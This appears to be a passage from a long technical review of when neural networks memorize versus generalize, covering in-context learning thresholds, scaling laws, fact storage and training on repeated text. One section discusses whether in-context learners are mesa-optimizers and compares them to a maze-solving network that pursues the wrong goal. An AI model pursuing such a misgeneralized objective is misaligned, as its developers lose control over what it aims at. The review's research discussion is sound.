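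This kind of circuit can also generalize. In a simplified version, when the task vector had room for about 100 numbers and there were enough chains, the circuit learned to carry transition statistics for chains it had never seen. With few chains, it memorized even with the same room, so too few tasks, rather than too little capacity, caused the memorizing here.

#### Two thresholds

All the networks began in the 1-Gen phase. What happened next depended on the number of chains:

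| Number of chains | After early training | After long training |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | 1-Mem | 2-Mem |
| About 94 to 7,000 | 2-Gen | 2-Mem |
| More than about 7,000 | 2-Gen | 2-Gen |

Above the threshold of 94 chains, the induction head forms before the network can memorize the chains. This happens because memorizing takes longer with more chains, while the induction head takes about the same time to form however many there are. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the speed of each process. Slowing the growth of the induction head, without changing the network's design, roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the network which chain it was seeing, which speeds up memorizing, raised it about tenfold.

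The threshold near 7,000 chains probably comes from limited capacity. Between the two thresholds, the time a network spends in the 2-Gen phase before it memorizes grows as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. By this power law alone, a network with 6,000 chains would spend 36 times as long in that phase as one with 1,000. An estimate of how many chains the network could store gave a similar limit, about 5,000.

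In the simplified memorizing circuit, the capacity limit depended mainly on the size of the task vector and on the layers that turn it into probabilities. Removing one of those layers cut the limit by a factor of ten. The part that identifies the chain had little effect on the limit, so the bottleneck is retrieving the stored tables.

The evidence for the upper threshold is weaker than the evidence for the lower one. Gibson and colleagues could change the speed of each circuit directly, but they had to estimate the upper threshold by extrapolating from networks that did memorize. A network trained on 8,000 chains could still memorize them if it were trained for longer than anyone has tried.

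### When longer training undoes generalization

With an intermediate number of tasks, a network first generalizes and later memorizes, which researchers call transient generalization. Aaditya Singh and colleagues described it in 2023 in transformers that learned to classify items from examples in the input, then lost the ability as training continued.

The network generalizes first and memorizes later, the reverse of grokking, because the memorizing solution fits the training data better here. Training therefore keeps pushing toward that solution after the network has learned to generalize.

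Nguyen and Reddy's model explains how the copying circuit can fade. Once the circuit works, little loss remains, so memorization slows dramatically but continues. As the feed-forward layers store more labels, copying contributes less to the answer, and weight decay shrinks the attention weights that support it. In their network, copying faded only when they applied stronger weight decay to the attention layer than to the rest. The model predicts that copying would survive if the attention layer had no weight decay.

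The training loss may not show the change. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) compares training on 10 and 100 regression tasks with ten slopes each. The training loss fell steadily in both cases. The loss on new tasks also fell steadily with 100 tasks, but with 10 it rose as the network memorized. A developer therefore has to test on tasks absent from training to notice the problem.

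Raventós and colleagues measured when this turn came in their small networks. With up to about 1,000 tasks, the number of training steps a network took to come closest to ridge regression grew as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks roughly doubled the number of steps. With more tasks than that, networks kept getting closer to ridge regression until training ended.

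Scarce training compute can therefore favour generalization when tasks are also limited. A short run may end before the network has memorized its tasks, and a small network may be unable to store them at all. But a run that is too short leaves the network with a crude strategy such as 1-Gen. The best stopping point depends on the number of tasks.

Adding tasks avoids this tradeoff and doesn't necessarily take more compute. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) finds that diverse tasks can speed up training, because a network first learns the structure they share and then learns the differences quickly. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) spreads a fixed 1.2 million training sequences over between 24 and 192 tasks. More tasks improved performance on new ones, but one of the two types of learner became less accurate on its training tasks.

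These results partly support Hubinger and colleagues' argument that diverse tasks favour procedures that work out an answer for each input. The networks relied on stored solutions when there were few tasks and used a general method when there were many. But with an intermediate number of tasks, a longer run replaced the general method with stored solutions. Hubinger and colleagues' simple model doesn't account for this, because in it the size of the training budget doesn't affect which approach is preferable.

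### Are in-context learners mesa-optimizers?

A network that performs ridge regression internally is solving an optimization problem, at least in effect. Whether it runs an optimization procedure depends on how it computes the answer.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent. Suppose a linear model starts with all its slopes at zero and takes one step on the n examples in the input, with step size s. Its prediction for a new input x_q is then

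(s/n) × sum over examples of y_i × (x_i·x_q)

A simplified attention layer does the same calculation without changing any of the transformer's weights. It takes the dot product of the new input with each earlier one, x_i·x_q, and adds up the targets weighted by these products. For example, with the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2), a step size of 0.4 and a new input of 3, the two examples contribute 0.6 and 2.4. The prediction is therefore 3, which is correct for a slope of 1.

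The researchers then trained such layers on regression tasks from random starting weights. The trained layers made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, even on inputs with a different scale from the training data. Blending the trained weights with the hand-built ones gave the same loss, which is good evidence that the layers used the same method and didn't just produce similar answers.

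Those layers trained directly on regression problems. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, instead trained transformers to predict the next item in a sequence, which is closer to how language models learn. In the simplest sequences, each item was a fixed linear function of the one before it, and the function changed from sequence to sequence. The researchers proposed that the network fits its own linear model Φ to the items s_1, s_2 and so on by reducing

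sum over past steps of ½‖s_(j+1) − Φs_j‖²

For this to work, the network first has to combine each item with its predecessor. The researchers could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output. They call the whole mechanism a mesa-optimizer because training produced it without anyone designing it.

*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent on the sequence in its context if the first items of the training sequences meet a certain condition. This procedure recovers the true pattern only under a stronger condition, so training can produce an optimizer that doesn't solve the task it was trained on.

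#### Doubts about the gradient descent account

The evidence is much weaker for full-sized transformers. von Oswald and colleagues expected their 2022 results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Raventós and colleagues wrote that testing whether trained transformers match the proposed constructions would take more experiments. Lu and colleagues see no consensus on which algorithm full transformers use, even for linear regression. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) raises the question for language models.

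Matching outputs can't show which procedure a network uses, because different procedures can give the same answer. Ridge regression has an exact formula, but a network could approximate its solution through repeated gradient steps or another method. The circuits that Gibson and colleagues traced don't resemble gradient descent. An induction head looks up what followed earlier occurrences of a state, and the memorizing circuit recognizes a chain and retrieves its table.

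These experiments also make the distinction between memorizing and search less clear. The memorizing predictor's formula resembles a search, since it scores every stored task against the examples and gives more weight to the ones that fit. Ridge regression, by contrast, uses no list of candidates. But the memorizing circuit in the Markov chain networks compresses the evidence into a task vector and decodes it, with no sign that it checks the chains one by one. So a formula that describes a network's behaviour is poor evidence about whether the network searches.

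#### A learning algorithm without a goal

If a transformer runs gradient descent on the examples in its input, it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer. Its objective is to fit a small internal model to those examples. This is very different from an objective about the outside world, such as reaching the corner of a maze, which could lead a system to choose actions its developer didn't want.

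Nothing in the training set-up favours the development of such a goal in these networks. The next item in a training sequence comes from the dataset whatever the network predicts, so the network can lower its loss only by making better predictions, not by influencing what comes next.

An in-context learner can apply a working procedure in a situation where it gives the wrong result. In the example with slopes of −1 and 2, the memorizing predictor assigned more probability to 2 as it received more evidence for a slope of 1. This is a little like the maze network that plans an efficient route to the old corner, but the predictor has a mistaken assumption about which tasks exist, while the maze network has the wrong destination. More varied training tasks can correct the predictor's assumption. They would correct the maze network's destination only if some of the new mazes had the exit somewhere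 else.

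## Language models on fresh text with a limited compute budget

The networks in the previous two sections were trained on the same examples or tasks many times. A language model trained in a single pass through web text sees most passages only once, so it gains little from memorizing them word for word. When text is plentiful and compute is limited, training ends before the model has learned everything it could from the text. What it fails to learn depends partly on whether the developer saved compute by using a smaller model or a shorter training run.

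### Limits from size and limits from data

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways the loss falls as a developer adds data or parameters. One of them, variance-limited scaling, occurs when a small network is trained on a very large dataset. The network is already close to the lowest loss that a network of its size can reach, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/D, where D is the number of examples. Ten times the data therefore removes nine tenths of the gap. More data can't reduce the lowest reachable loss, which takes a larger network.

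Resolution-limited scaling describes how the loss falls as the scarce resource grows. Suppose the data lie on a smooth surface with d dimensions, and the network divides the surface into patches and makes a simple prediction on each. The number of patches grows with the number of parameters or, if data are scarce, with the number of examples. Halving the width of every patch takes 2^d times as many patches, so the loss falls slowly when d is large. Bahri and colleagues consider a scaling exponent of 4/d typical for some networks. With that exponent and d = 20, ten times as many parameters reduce the loss only by a factor of 1.6.

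Each of the two patterns can apply to data or to network size, which gives four regimes. A small language model with ample text is limited by the resolution its size allows. The predicted exponents fitted artificial data well but ordinary image datasets less clearly, and text may not form a smooth surface.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that scaling laws imply a limit to how far extra text can make up for a small model. For example, suppose both exponents in the Chinchilla formula are one third. At the best split of compute, limited size and limited text then contribute equally to the excess loss, so unlimited text would remove half of it. A model one eighth the size has twice as much excess loss from its limited size, so even with unlimited text it would only match the larger model, and an even smaller one would never catch up.

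### Which skills a budget cuts off

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, such as a fact or an algorithm, which they call quanta. A model either has a given piece or lacks it. Training acquires the pieces in order of how often they help with a prediction, and the k-th most common one helps with a share of predictions proportional to

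1/k^(1+a)

where a sets how quickly the frequencies fall. If every skill takes c parameters, a model with N parameters has room for about N/c skills. If the first skill takes T steps to learn and learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, a run of S steps on fresh data has time for (S/T)^(1/(1+a)) skills.

Suppose a is 1, each skill takes a million parameters, and the most common skill takes 100 steps. Skill k then takes 100k² steps. A model with 100 million parameters and a million training steps learns 100 skills. The other rows of the table show three ways to train with a quarter of the compute.

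| Parameters | Steps | Skills learned | Predictions that need a missing skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 million | 100 | 0.6% |
| 25 million | 1 million | 25 | 2.4% |
| 100 million | 250,000 | 50 | 1.2% |
| 63 million | 397,000 | 63 | 1.0% |

Reducing either model size or training time removes the rarest skills. The 25-million-parameter model trains long enough to learn 100 skills but has the capacity for only 25. The large model learns only 50 in its short run, and because it has the capacity for 100, it could learn the other 50 if training resumed.

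Frequencies in real text seem to fall much more slowly. Michaud and colleagues measured a loss exponent of 0.083 across the Pythia models, a family of open language models of different sizes, and in their theory this exponent equals a. With that value, a training run that learned 100 skills would learn 28 if it were cut to a quarter of its length, only slightly more than the 25 that fit in the quarter-size model.

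The formula for steps is also doubtful. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency only under plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with optimizers that rescale each update. It proposes an alternative in which the network learns skills one after another, so the number learned grows in proportion to the number of steps.

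Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on 500 artificial subtasks with unequal frequencies. In each one, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. Networks learned each subtask suddenly after a plateau, roughly in order of frequency, but the average loss still fell smoothly. The evidence from the Pythia language models was more mixed, because the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but the loss on most improved at several sizes. The theory could explain the second pattern only if several skills contributed to each prediction.

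The order in which language models learn tasks depends on more than frequency. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that they learn component tasks before the composite tasks that use them. A search procedure is composite, so a model trained on a tight compute budget might learn the heuristics the procedure would build on but not the procedure itself. These experiments didn't test for a search procedure, though.

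### Competition inside a small network

Rare skills are at a disadvantage even when a small network could represent them. Huang and colleagues studied networks that learn several regression tasks with a shared set of internal features, and proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task.

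For example, suppose one task makes up 92 percent of the data and another 8 percent, and each task's features contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The common task's first three features have utilities of 0.92, 0.23 and 0.10, and the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.08. A network with room for three features therefore learns only the common task's features, even though a single feature would capture most of the rare task.

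When a narrow network changes its weights to fit a rare example, updates for common tasks overwrite the change before the next rare example arrives. A wide network has already learned the common tasks well, so their gradients are small and the change persists.

The researchers looked for the same effect in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens. They added two invented tasks to the text, comparison and modular addition on arbitrary tokens, and held back half the questions for testing. When the tasks were rare, only the larger models learned them, and these models also answered the held-back questions. With the total number of comparison examples fixed, models learned the task less well when the examples came in bunches 100 batches apart than when they were spread evenly.

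Gradient measurements supported the explanation. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often conflicted with those that would improve the comparison task, while in the billion-parameter model the two were almost independent. The experiments didn't cover small models trained for far longer than usual, so they don't show how much of the deficit very long training could remove.

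### Simple statistics come first

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that image classifiers first learn to use averages and pairwise correlations in their input, and more complicated patterns only later. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar order in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

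Researchers generated artificial text that preserved only the frequencies of single tokens (unigrams) or of adjacent pairs (bigrams) in the training data. A model that relies on those frequencies should predict this text well. The models' loss on it reached a low point after 64 to 256 training steps, earlier for unigrams than for bigrams. The loss then rose until about step 1,000, as the models learned patterns of real text that the artificial text lacked. Later it fell again, apparently because the models had learned to infer the token frequencies from the input. In some small models, the loss then rose again.

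*Position* (2026), an essay on studying how training unfolds, cites two later findings as confirmation. A subnetwork for bigrams forms early in training, and early predictions correlate with unigram frequencies. The essay also raises the possibility that training favours frequent patterns, and that networks learn simple patterns first only because these tend to be frequent. The quantization model would predict the same order for the same reason.

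These phases occupy a tiny part of a normal run. Pythia models train for 143,000 steps, so a run with half the compute would still get past the bigram stage. A shorter run is more likely to miss abilities that appear late and suddenly. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes single-pass training in which useful internal features build up while the loss barely moves, and then the network suddenly learns the whole task. Unlike in grokking, the network doesn't memorize the training data first. Training and test performance are both poor until the jump, so a network stopped on the plateau has neither memorized its data nor learned to do the task.

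### One pass against many

In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) tested whether reusing data hurts even in a short run, as it should if compute-limited networks generalized because their data was fresh. They trained one image classifier on 50,000 images for 100 epochs and an identical one on 5 million images in a single pass, so both took the same number of steps. They measured error as the probability the network assigned to wrong labels.

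The two networks had similar test errors across many designs and learning rates, even though one had a hundred times as many distinct images. In a further test of 500 randomly chosen designs, the two errors were often within 3 percentage points of each other. The errors stayed close until the network with repeated images reached a training error of about 1 percent. After that, it had almost nothing left to learn, while the network with fresh images could keep improving.

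Network designs that learned quickly from fresh images also generalized well from repeated ones. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore suggest explaining generalization by how quickly training improves performance on new data. A network stopped early can generalize without fresh examples, because the first few passes mostly teach it patterns that also hold in new data.

The experiments covered only images, most of them synthetic. Charton and Kempe's multiplication networks are an exception, because repeated examples helped them find a rule that fresh examples didn't help them find. For language models, the value of repeated text depends on how many times it is repeated, which the next section covers.

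### How often a model must see a fact

Facts are a useful test of storage because a model can't deduce an invented person's birthday from a general rule. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. Each person's attributes, such as birth date, university and employer, carry about 47.6 bits in total. An exposure is one encounter with a fact, possibly in new wording, so a single pass through the text can include many exposures to the same fact.

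The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. Leaving aside the bits needed for names, a model with 100 million parameters could therefore store the facts about roughly 4.2 million people after 1,000 exposures each, or 2.1 million after 100.

When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, the model's capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. For facts seen 1,000 times, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Putting a special token before the useful passages reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold, because the model could learn which text was worth storing.

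#### Facts mixed into web text

In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into a billion tokens of web text and varied the number of exposures from 1 to 256. The models had about 42 million parameters and rarely learned facts with eight or fewer exposures. Most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 exposures.

By contrast, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a model could see biographies thousands of times and still recall almost none of them. They mixed 320,000 biographies into web text and trained a model with 70 million parameters. When biographies made up 25 percent of the tokens or less, the model recalled almost none of them after 32 billion tokens. They extended the run with a 20 percent share to 512 billion tokens, and recall was still close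 to zero after the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

The rate of exposure probably explains much of the difference. A fact seen 100 times in Lu and Zhang's billion tokens appears once every 10 million tokens. A biography seen 3,000 times in 512 billion tokens appears once every 171 million, so updates from 17 times as much other text can overwrite it between exposures. Gu and colleagues' model also had to store facts about 16 times as many people.

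They explain the threshold by the model's limited capacity. A model reduces its loss most by using capacity where it helps most, and when biographies appear below a certain frequency, even a well-trained model does better to use that capacity on web text. This suggested removing some of the biographies at random so that the others came up more often, and doing so made the model store more in total. Models showed a similar jump when learning to calculate the slope between two points, which requires a rule, so the threshold isn't specific to facts.

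#### What counts as an exposure

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, added paraphrased versions of 2,048 invented facts to training text. Accuracy on later questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. But in a 360-million-parameter model trained on English and Arabic, an exposure in one language counted as only 0.9 percent of an exposure in the other. With 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9 percent.

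They then replaced Arabic with a second copy of English that used different token numbers for the same words. Facts still didn't transfer between the copies, even in models with 7 billion parameters. The models could use a fact to answer questions with new wording, but only in the tokens in which they had learned it.

Existing models show a similar dependence on size and frequency. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics. In 16 models of known size, parameter count and the number of published works on a topic together explained 60 percent of the variation in accuracy. But frequency alone doesn't determine whether a model retains a particular fact. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through training and found that models learned some after 1 to 10 exposures in an interval and forgot others that had appeared more than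 1,000 times.

### A smaller model or a shorter run

At a fixed compute budget, the best balance between model size and amount of training text depends on what the developer wants the model to learn. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters on budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations. Compared with the usual optimum, larger models trained on less text did better on factual questions, while smaller models trained on more text did better on programming tasks. The difference remained when the training data contained equal shares of material relevant to each skill. The researchers suspect that facts require more parameters because they are harder to compress than code.

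Allen-Zhu and Li's results support the same conclusion. If one model is trained on each fact 1,000 times, the same compute could train a model 4.5 times as large on 2.2 times as many facts, 100 times each. The larger model would store 2.2 times as much, provided there are enough facts to fill either model.

Training a small model for longer doesn't easily make up for its size. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five Romanian language models trained on the same data. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, was trained on 791 tokens per parameter, and the largest, with 6 billion, on only 22. Even so, models with ten times as many parameters scored about 20 percentage points higher on a factual quiz, a much larger gain than the models got from continued training after an initial phase. The larger models also used more compute, so the comparison is not at equal compute.

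A training run can also be too short for a model to learn any individual facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) showed this with invented biographies. The models first learned general statistics, such as which universities are common. Performance then plateaued while the attention layers learned to connect a person's name with the place in the text where the model has to predict the fact. The models learned who attended which university only after this plateau. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, and it disappeared when the researchers supplied attention patterns from a model that had already passed it.

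Showing the model some people more often than others shortened the plateau but slowed the learning of facts about everyone else, so the best training mixture was more uneven for shorter runs. Short training and small model size limit learning in different ways. A short run may leave capacity unused because the model hasn't yet learned how to store and retrieve facts, whereas a small model may have learned how but lack room for rare facts.

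Developers can also save compute by using less precise arithmetic. Lu and Zhang compared ordinary 16-bit training with a simulated 4-bit format. On web text, the 4-bit models needed 1.5 times as many exposures to recall the same share of facts, although their loss was only about 2 percent higher. Rare facts make up so little of the text that a developer who tracks only the average loss could miss the poorer recall.

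### Do compute-limited models generalize because they can't memorize?

Small models store few rare facts. This partly supports the common argument that a model trained on fresh text with little compute must generalize, because it lacks the capacity and repeated exposure needed to memorize.

In a single pass, training measures the loss on each batch before updating the weights on it, so the training loss is already a test on mostly new text. Memorizing a passage that never reappears doesn't lower that loss, so the model learns general patterns that help it predict later text. This holds for large models with plenty of spare capacity as well as small ones, so limited capacity doesn't explain why models learn general patterns.

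The facts in *LMEnt* suggest that large models can retain details from very few exposures, and Huang and colleagues found that larger models kept more of what they had learned from rare examples. Evidence that models can recite text seen exactly once is harder to interpret. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) counts a passage as memorized if a model given its first 32 tokens can reproduce the next 32 exactly, but such a passage may be boilerplate that recurs in many documents.

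A model may complete a passage that it has never seen. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers removed every exact copy of 1,000 passages that an earlier model could complete, then trained a new model. It still completed a significant fraction of them. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that models often learn facts from documents they can't reproduce, so a failure to recite text doesn't show that a model stored nothing. *Apertus* (2025) found that models recited passages planted up to 128 times no more than baseline, even at 70 billion parameters, but the developers had used a training method designed to prevent recitation.

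The experiments with rare tasks are the strongest evidence against the argument that lack of room to memorize produces generalization. Small models were worse than large ones at learning the rules for comparison, modular addition and slopes, although by that argument they should have been better. Huang and colleagues suggest that a large model retains individual examples long enough to combine them into a rule, whereas a small model forgets each one before the next arrives. A small model trained on fresh text does generalize, but mainly in patterns common enough for it to retain with its limited capacity.

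## Language models trained on repeated text

A developer who has run out of fresh text can still use more compute by training a larger model or training on the same text again. Most research on repetition measures how it affects the loss on new text. Fewer studies examine what the models learned, and whether they memorized passages instead of learning general procedures.

### How much an extra epoch is worth

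In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens had a final loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained for one epoch on 178 billion.

They summarized the runs by replacing D in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller number, the effective data:

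D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))

The constant R*, estimated at about 15, sets how quickly repeats lose value. Four epochs count as 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 epochs as 10.5, and 44 epochs as about 15. The ceiling is 16, so no amount of repetition can reduce the loss below what one pass over 16 times as much fresh text would achieve. A similar adjustment discounts parameters beyond the number that suits the unique text.

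D′ never falls as R grows, so the formula can't predict a rising loss, but real losses can rise. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge this and report that their formula badly underestimated the loss of models trained for 44 epochs, which began to get worse partway through. Chai and Xiong compared each of 80 repeated runs with a single pass over the same unique text by a model of the same size, and 21 of the repeated runs ended with the higher loss. No choice of R* can reproduce that result, because D′ is never smaller than U.

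### A penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues keep every training token at full value and add a separate charge for repetition:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(RU)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

The penalty grows with the number of extra epochs and the number of parameters per unique token. P was about 0.023 in the runs on web text with ordinary weight decay. With that single constant, the formula explained 95 percent of the variation in loss among runs of more than one epoch, compared with 58 percent for the effective-data formula. A version with adjustable exponents explained over 99 percent. In that version, doubling the number of extra epochs roughly triples the penalty.

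They also tested how well each formula worked for planning new training runs, which is harder than fitting old ones. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations available, they trained the model that each formula predicted would be best. The plain Chinchilla formula's model had 700 million parameters, trained for 10 epochs and reached a perplexity of 20.4 (perplexity is the number of equally likely next tokens that would be as hard to predict). The effective-data formula's model had 950 million parameters, trained for 7 epochs and reached 19.3. The model from their own formula had 2.2 billion parameters, trained for only 3 epochs and reached 17.7.

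Muennighoff and colleagues advised using extra compute to increase epochs faster than parameters. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the older effective-data formula, whose constants came from a different group's training runs. When they refitted those constants to Muennighoff and colleagues' single-epoch runs, the formula also favoured larger models and fewer epochs.

### Value and cost measured separately

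Developers with a fixed collection of text need to know whether training for another epoch is better than stopping, while those who could collect more need to know how much worse repeated text is than fresh text at the same compute. Chai and Xiong measured both in models with 23 to 361 million parameters.

For the value of a repeated token, they found the number of fresh tokens, U_eq, that gives the same loss in one pass as the repeated run, and calculated

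η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

An η of 1 means that repeated text is as good as fresh text, and 0 means that it is worthless. In one case, a model with 59 million parameters made two passes over 25 billion tokens and reached the loss it would have reached on 46.2 billion fresh tokens. The second pass was therefore worth 21.2 billion fresh tokens, which gives η = 0.85. The loss was falling so slowly by then that noise could put η anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12.

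Across the main set of runs, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. After that, the value depended on the training budget. With eight epochs, repeated tokens were worth about 0.65 on average at 300 training tokens per parameter, but nothing at all at five. Chai and Xiong call the point where the average falls to one half the critical epoch count:

R_c = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

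The cost is the excess loss over a model of the same size trained on D fresh tokens. It depends on the same combination of quantities as Lovelace and colleagues' penalty:

excess loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) × N/U

The unit is bits per byte, the number of bits needed to encode each byte of text (about one letter in English). N here includes the embeddings, the weights that turn each token into a list of numbers.

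Take a model with 0.3 billion parameters trained for four epochs, ignoring the small difference between counting and not counting embeddings:

| | 6 billion unique tokens | 0.6 billion unique tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens, D | 24 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 80 | 8 |
| z | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Excess loss, bits per byte | 0.0027 | 0.031 |
| Critical epoch count | 7.7 | 4.4 |

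With 6 billion unique tokens, training on repeated text gives almost the same loss as training on fresh text. Chai and Xiong treat any difference below 0.002 as noise. With 600 million unique tokens, the increase in loss from repetition is nearly 12 times as large. That is about 3 percent of the total loss if the total is around 1 bit per byte, as it was for their 59-million-parameter model. Four epochs on the smaller dataset are still better than one, since the run stops just short of the critical count and its 1.8 billion repeated tokens reduce the loss as much as slightly more than 0.9 billion fresh ones would.

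This is consistent with the older finding that training for four epochs gives barely higher loss than training on fresh text. Muennighoff and colleagues' 8.7-billion-parameter model had z = 0.59, for an excess loss of roughly 0.01. The four-epoch rule therefore applies to models with about five unique tokens per parameter, and it allows too much repetition when text is scarcer.

The constants depend on how the models were trained. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, and Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cuts P by about 70 percent.

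### Do larger models tolerate fewer epochs?

For a larger model, the disadvantage of repeating text depends on whether the amount of unique text grows with the model. In the example, a model ten times as large with the same 6 billion unique tokens has z = 1.5, so the disadvantage of four epochs is as large as it was for the small model with 0.6 billion. With 60 billion unique tokens, z returns to 0.15.

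Chai and Xiong's experiments match this. When every model trained on the same billion unique tokens, the loss was lowest after 15.3 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and after 3.6 epochs for one with 2 billion. When the amount of unique text grew in proportion to model size, the best number of epochs on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

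Studies that seem to disagree about repetition often differ in what they hold fixed as models grow. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, mixed a fixed collection of 100 million specialized tokens with general web text. On one collection, Proof-Pile-2, 16 passes were better than 8 for a model with 50 million parameters. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes gave the lower loss in all 12 paired comparisons and used half the training tokens. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, instead increased the training tokens and the specialized text in proportion to model size, and found that the best number of repeats rose slightly in larger models.

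The evidence also conflicts on how the type of text affects the value of repetition. Li and colleagues found that domains that were easier to predict, and so had a lower loss, benefited from more repeats, with mathematics doing best at about five. Chai and Xiong found that text with more predictable word frequencies, especially code, suffered more from heavy repetition. The difference may arise because Li and colleagues mixed each domain with web text, while Chai and Xiong trained on one source at a time. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), the best results on web text came after 9 to 14 epochs at one model size. The best epoch count in one set-up is therefore a poor guide to the best count in another.

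#### When the repeats come

The order of the text can change the result even when two runs have the same model size, unique tokens and epochs. Chai and Xiong normally went through the whole collection before starting again. When they instead replayed each section several times in a row, the loss on new text rose by as much as 0.46 bits per byte, far more than the increase from repetition in the worked example.

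Replaying sections in a row also nearly removed the gap between loss on new text and loss on training text, perhaps because the model had forgotten most of the earlier sections by the end. Researchers often treat a large gap as a sign of memorizing, but here the gap shrank while the model got worse, so a small gap is weak evidence that a model has learned general patterns.

### Repeating a small part of the text

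Most developers train on a few high-quality sources several times, and the software that removes duplicates misses some copies of other documents. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, studied this uneven repetition by training models on 100 billion tokens. Typically, 90 percent of the tokens were fresh text and 10 percent came from a small subset repeated many times.

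Repeating data did the most harm at an intermediate number of repeats. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst case was repeating 0.1% of the data about 100 times, which reduced its performance on new text to about that of a model with 340 to 400 million parameters. Repeating a large subset a few times, or a tiny subset thousands of times, did much less harm.

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in which the training budget grew with model size, as it does in practice. They kept the share of repeated tokens at 10 percent and varied how many documents those tokens came from.

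| Parameters | Most harmful number of repeats | Size of the repeated subset |
|---|---|---|
| 34 million | About 1,400 | About 50,000 tokens |
| 344 million | About 155 | About 4.5 million tokens |

At its worst point, the larger model reached a loss that would have taken only 67 percent of the compute without repetition. Repeated data made up a tenth of the training tokens but wasted a third of the compute. The loss rose by only a few percent, but loss falls so slowly with compute that undoing even a small increase takes much more compute. The 67 percent figure is less certain than the existence of the peak, because converting loss to compute relies on a curve fitted to just six runs. Across model sizes, the most harmful number of repeats fell almost in inverse proportion to the number of parameters (as N^−0.96).

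#### Why the middle is worst

Hernandez and colleagues explain the peak by what training rewards. Their rough figures are a loss of 2.0 per token for the 800-million-parameter model, 2.2 for a model half its size, and zero on text that a model has fully memorized. If the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth at the cost of doing only as well as the smaller one on everything else, its average training loss is

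0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so the exchange lowers the training loss even though it makes the model much worse on new text. The exchange isn't always possible, because a large subset repeated a few times may be too much to memorize. A tiny subset takes up so little of the model's capacity that memorizing it does little harm. The model can memorize a subset of intermediate size, but doing so may use a large part of its capacity.

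This is a hypothesis about the cause, and Chudnovsky and colleagues' experiments can't settle it because the researchers measured only loss. They did show that the peak need not come from anything specific to language models, since linear regression on duplicated examples produces the same shape when the learner can't observe some of the inputs that determine the answer.

### How much a model can memorize

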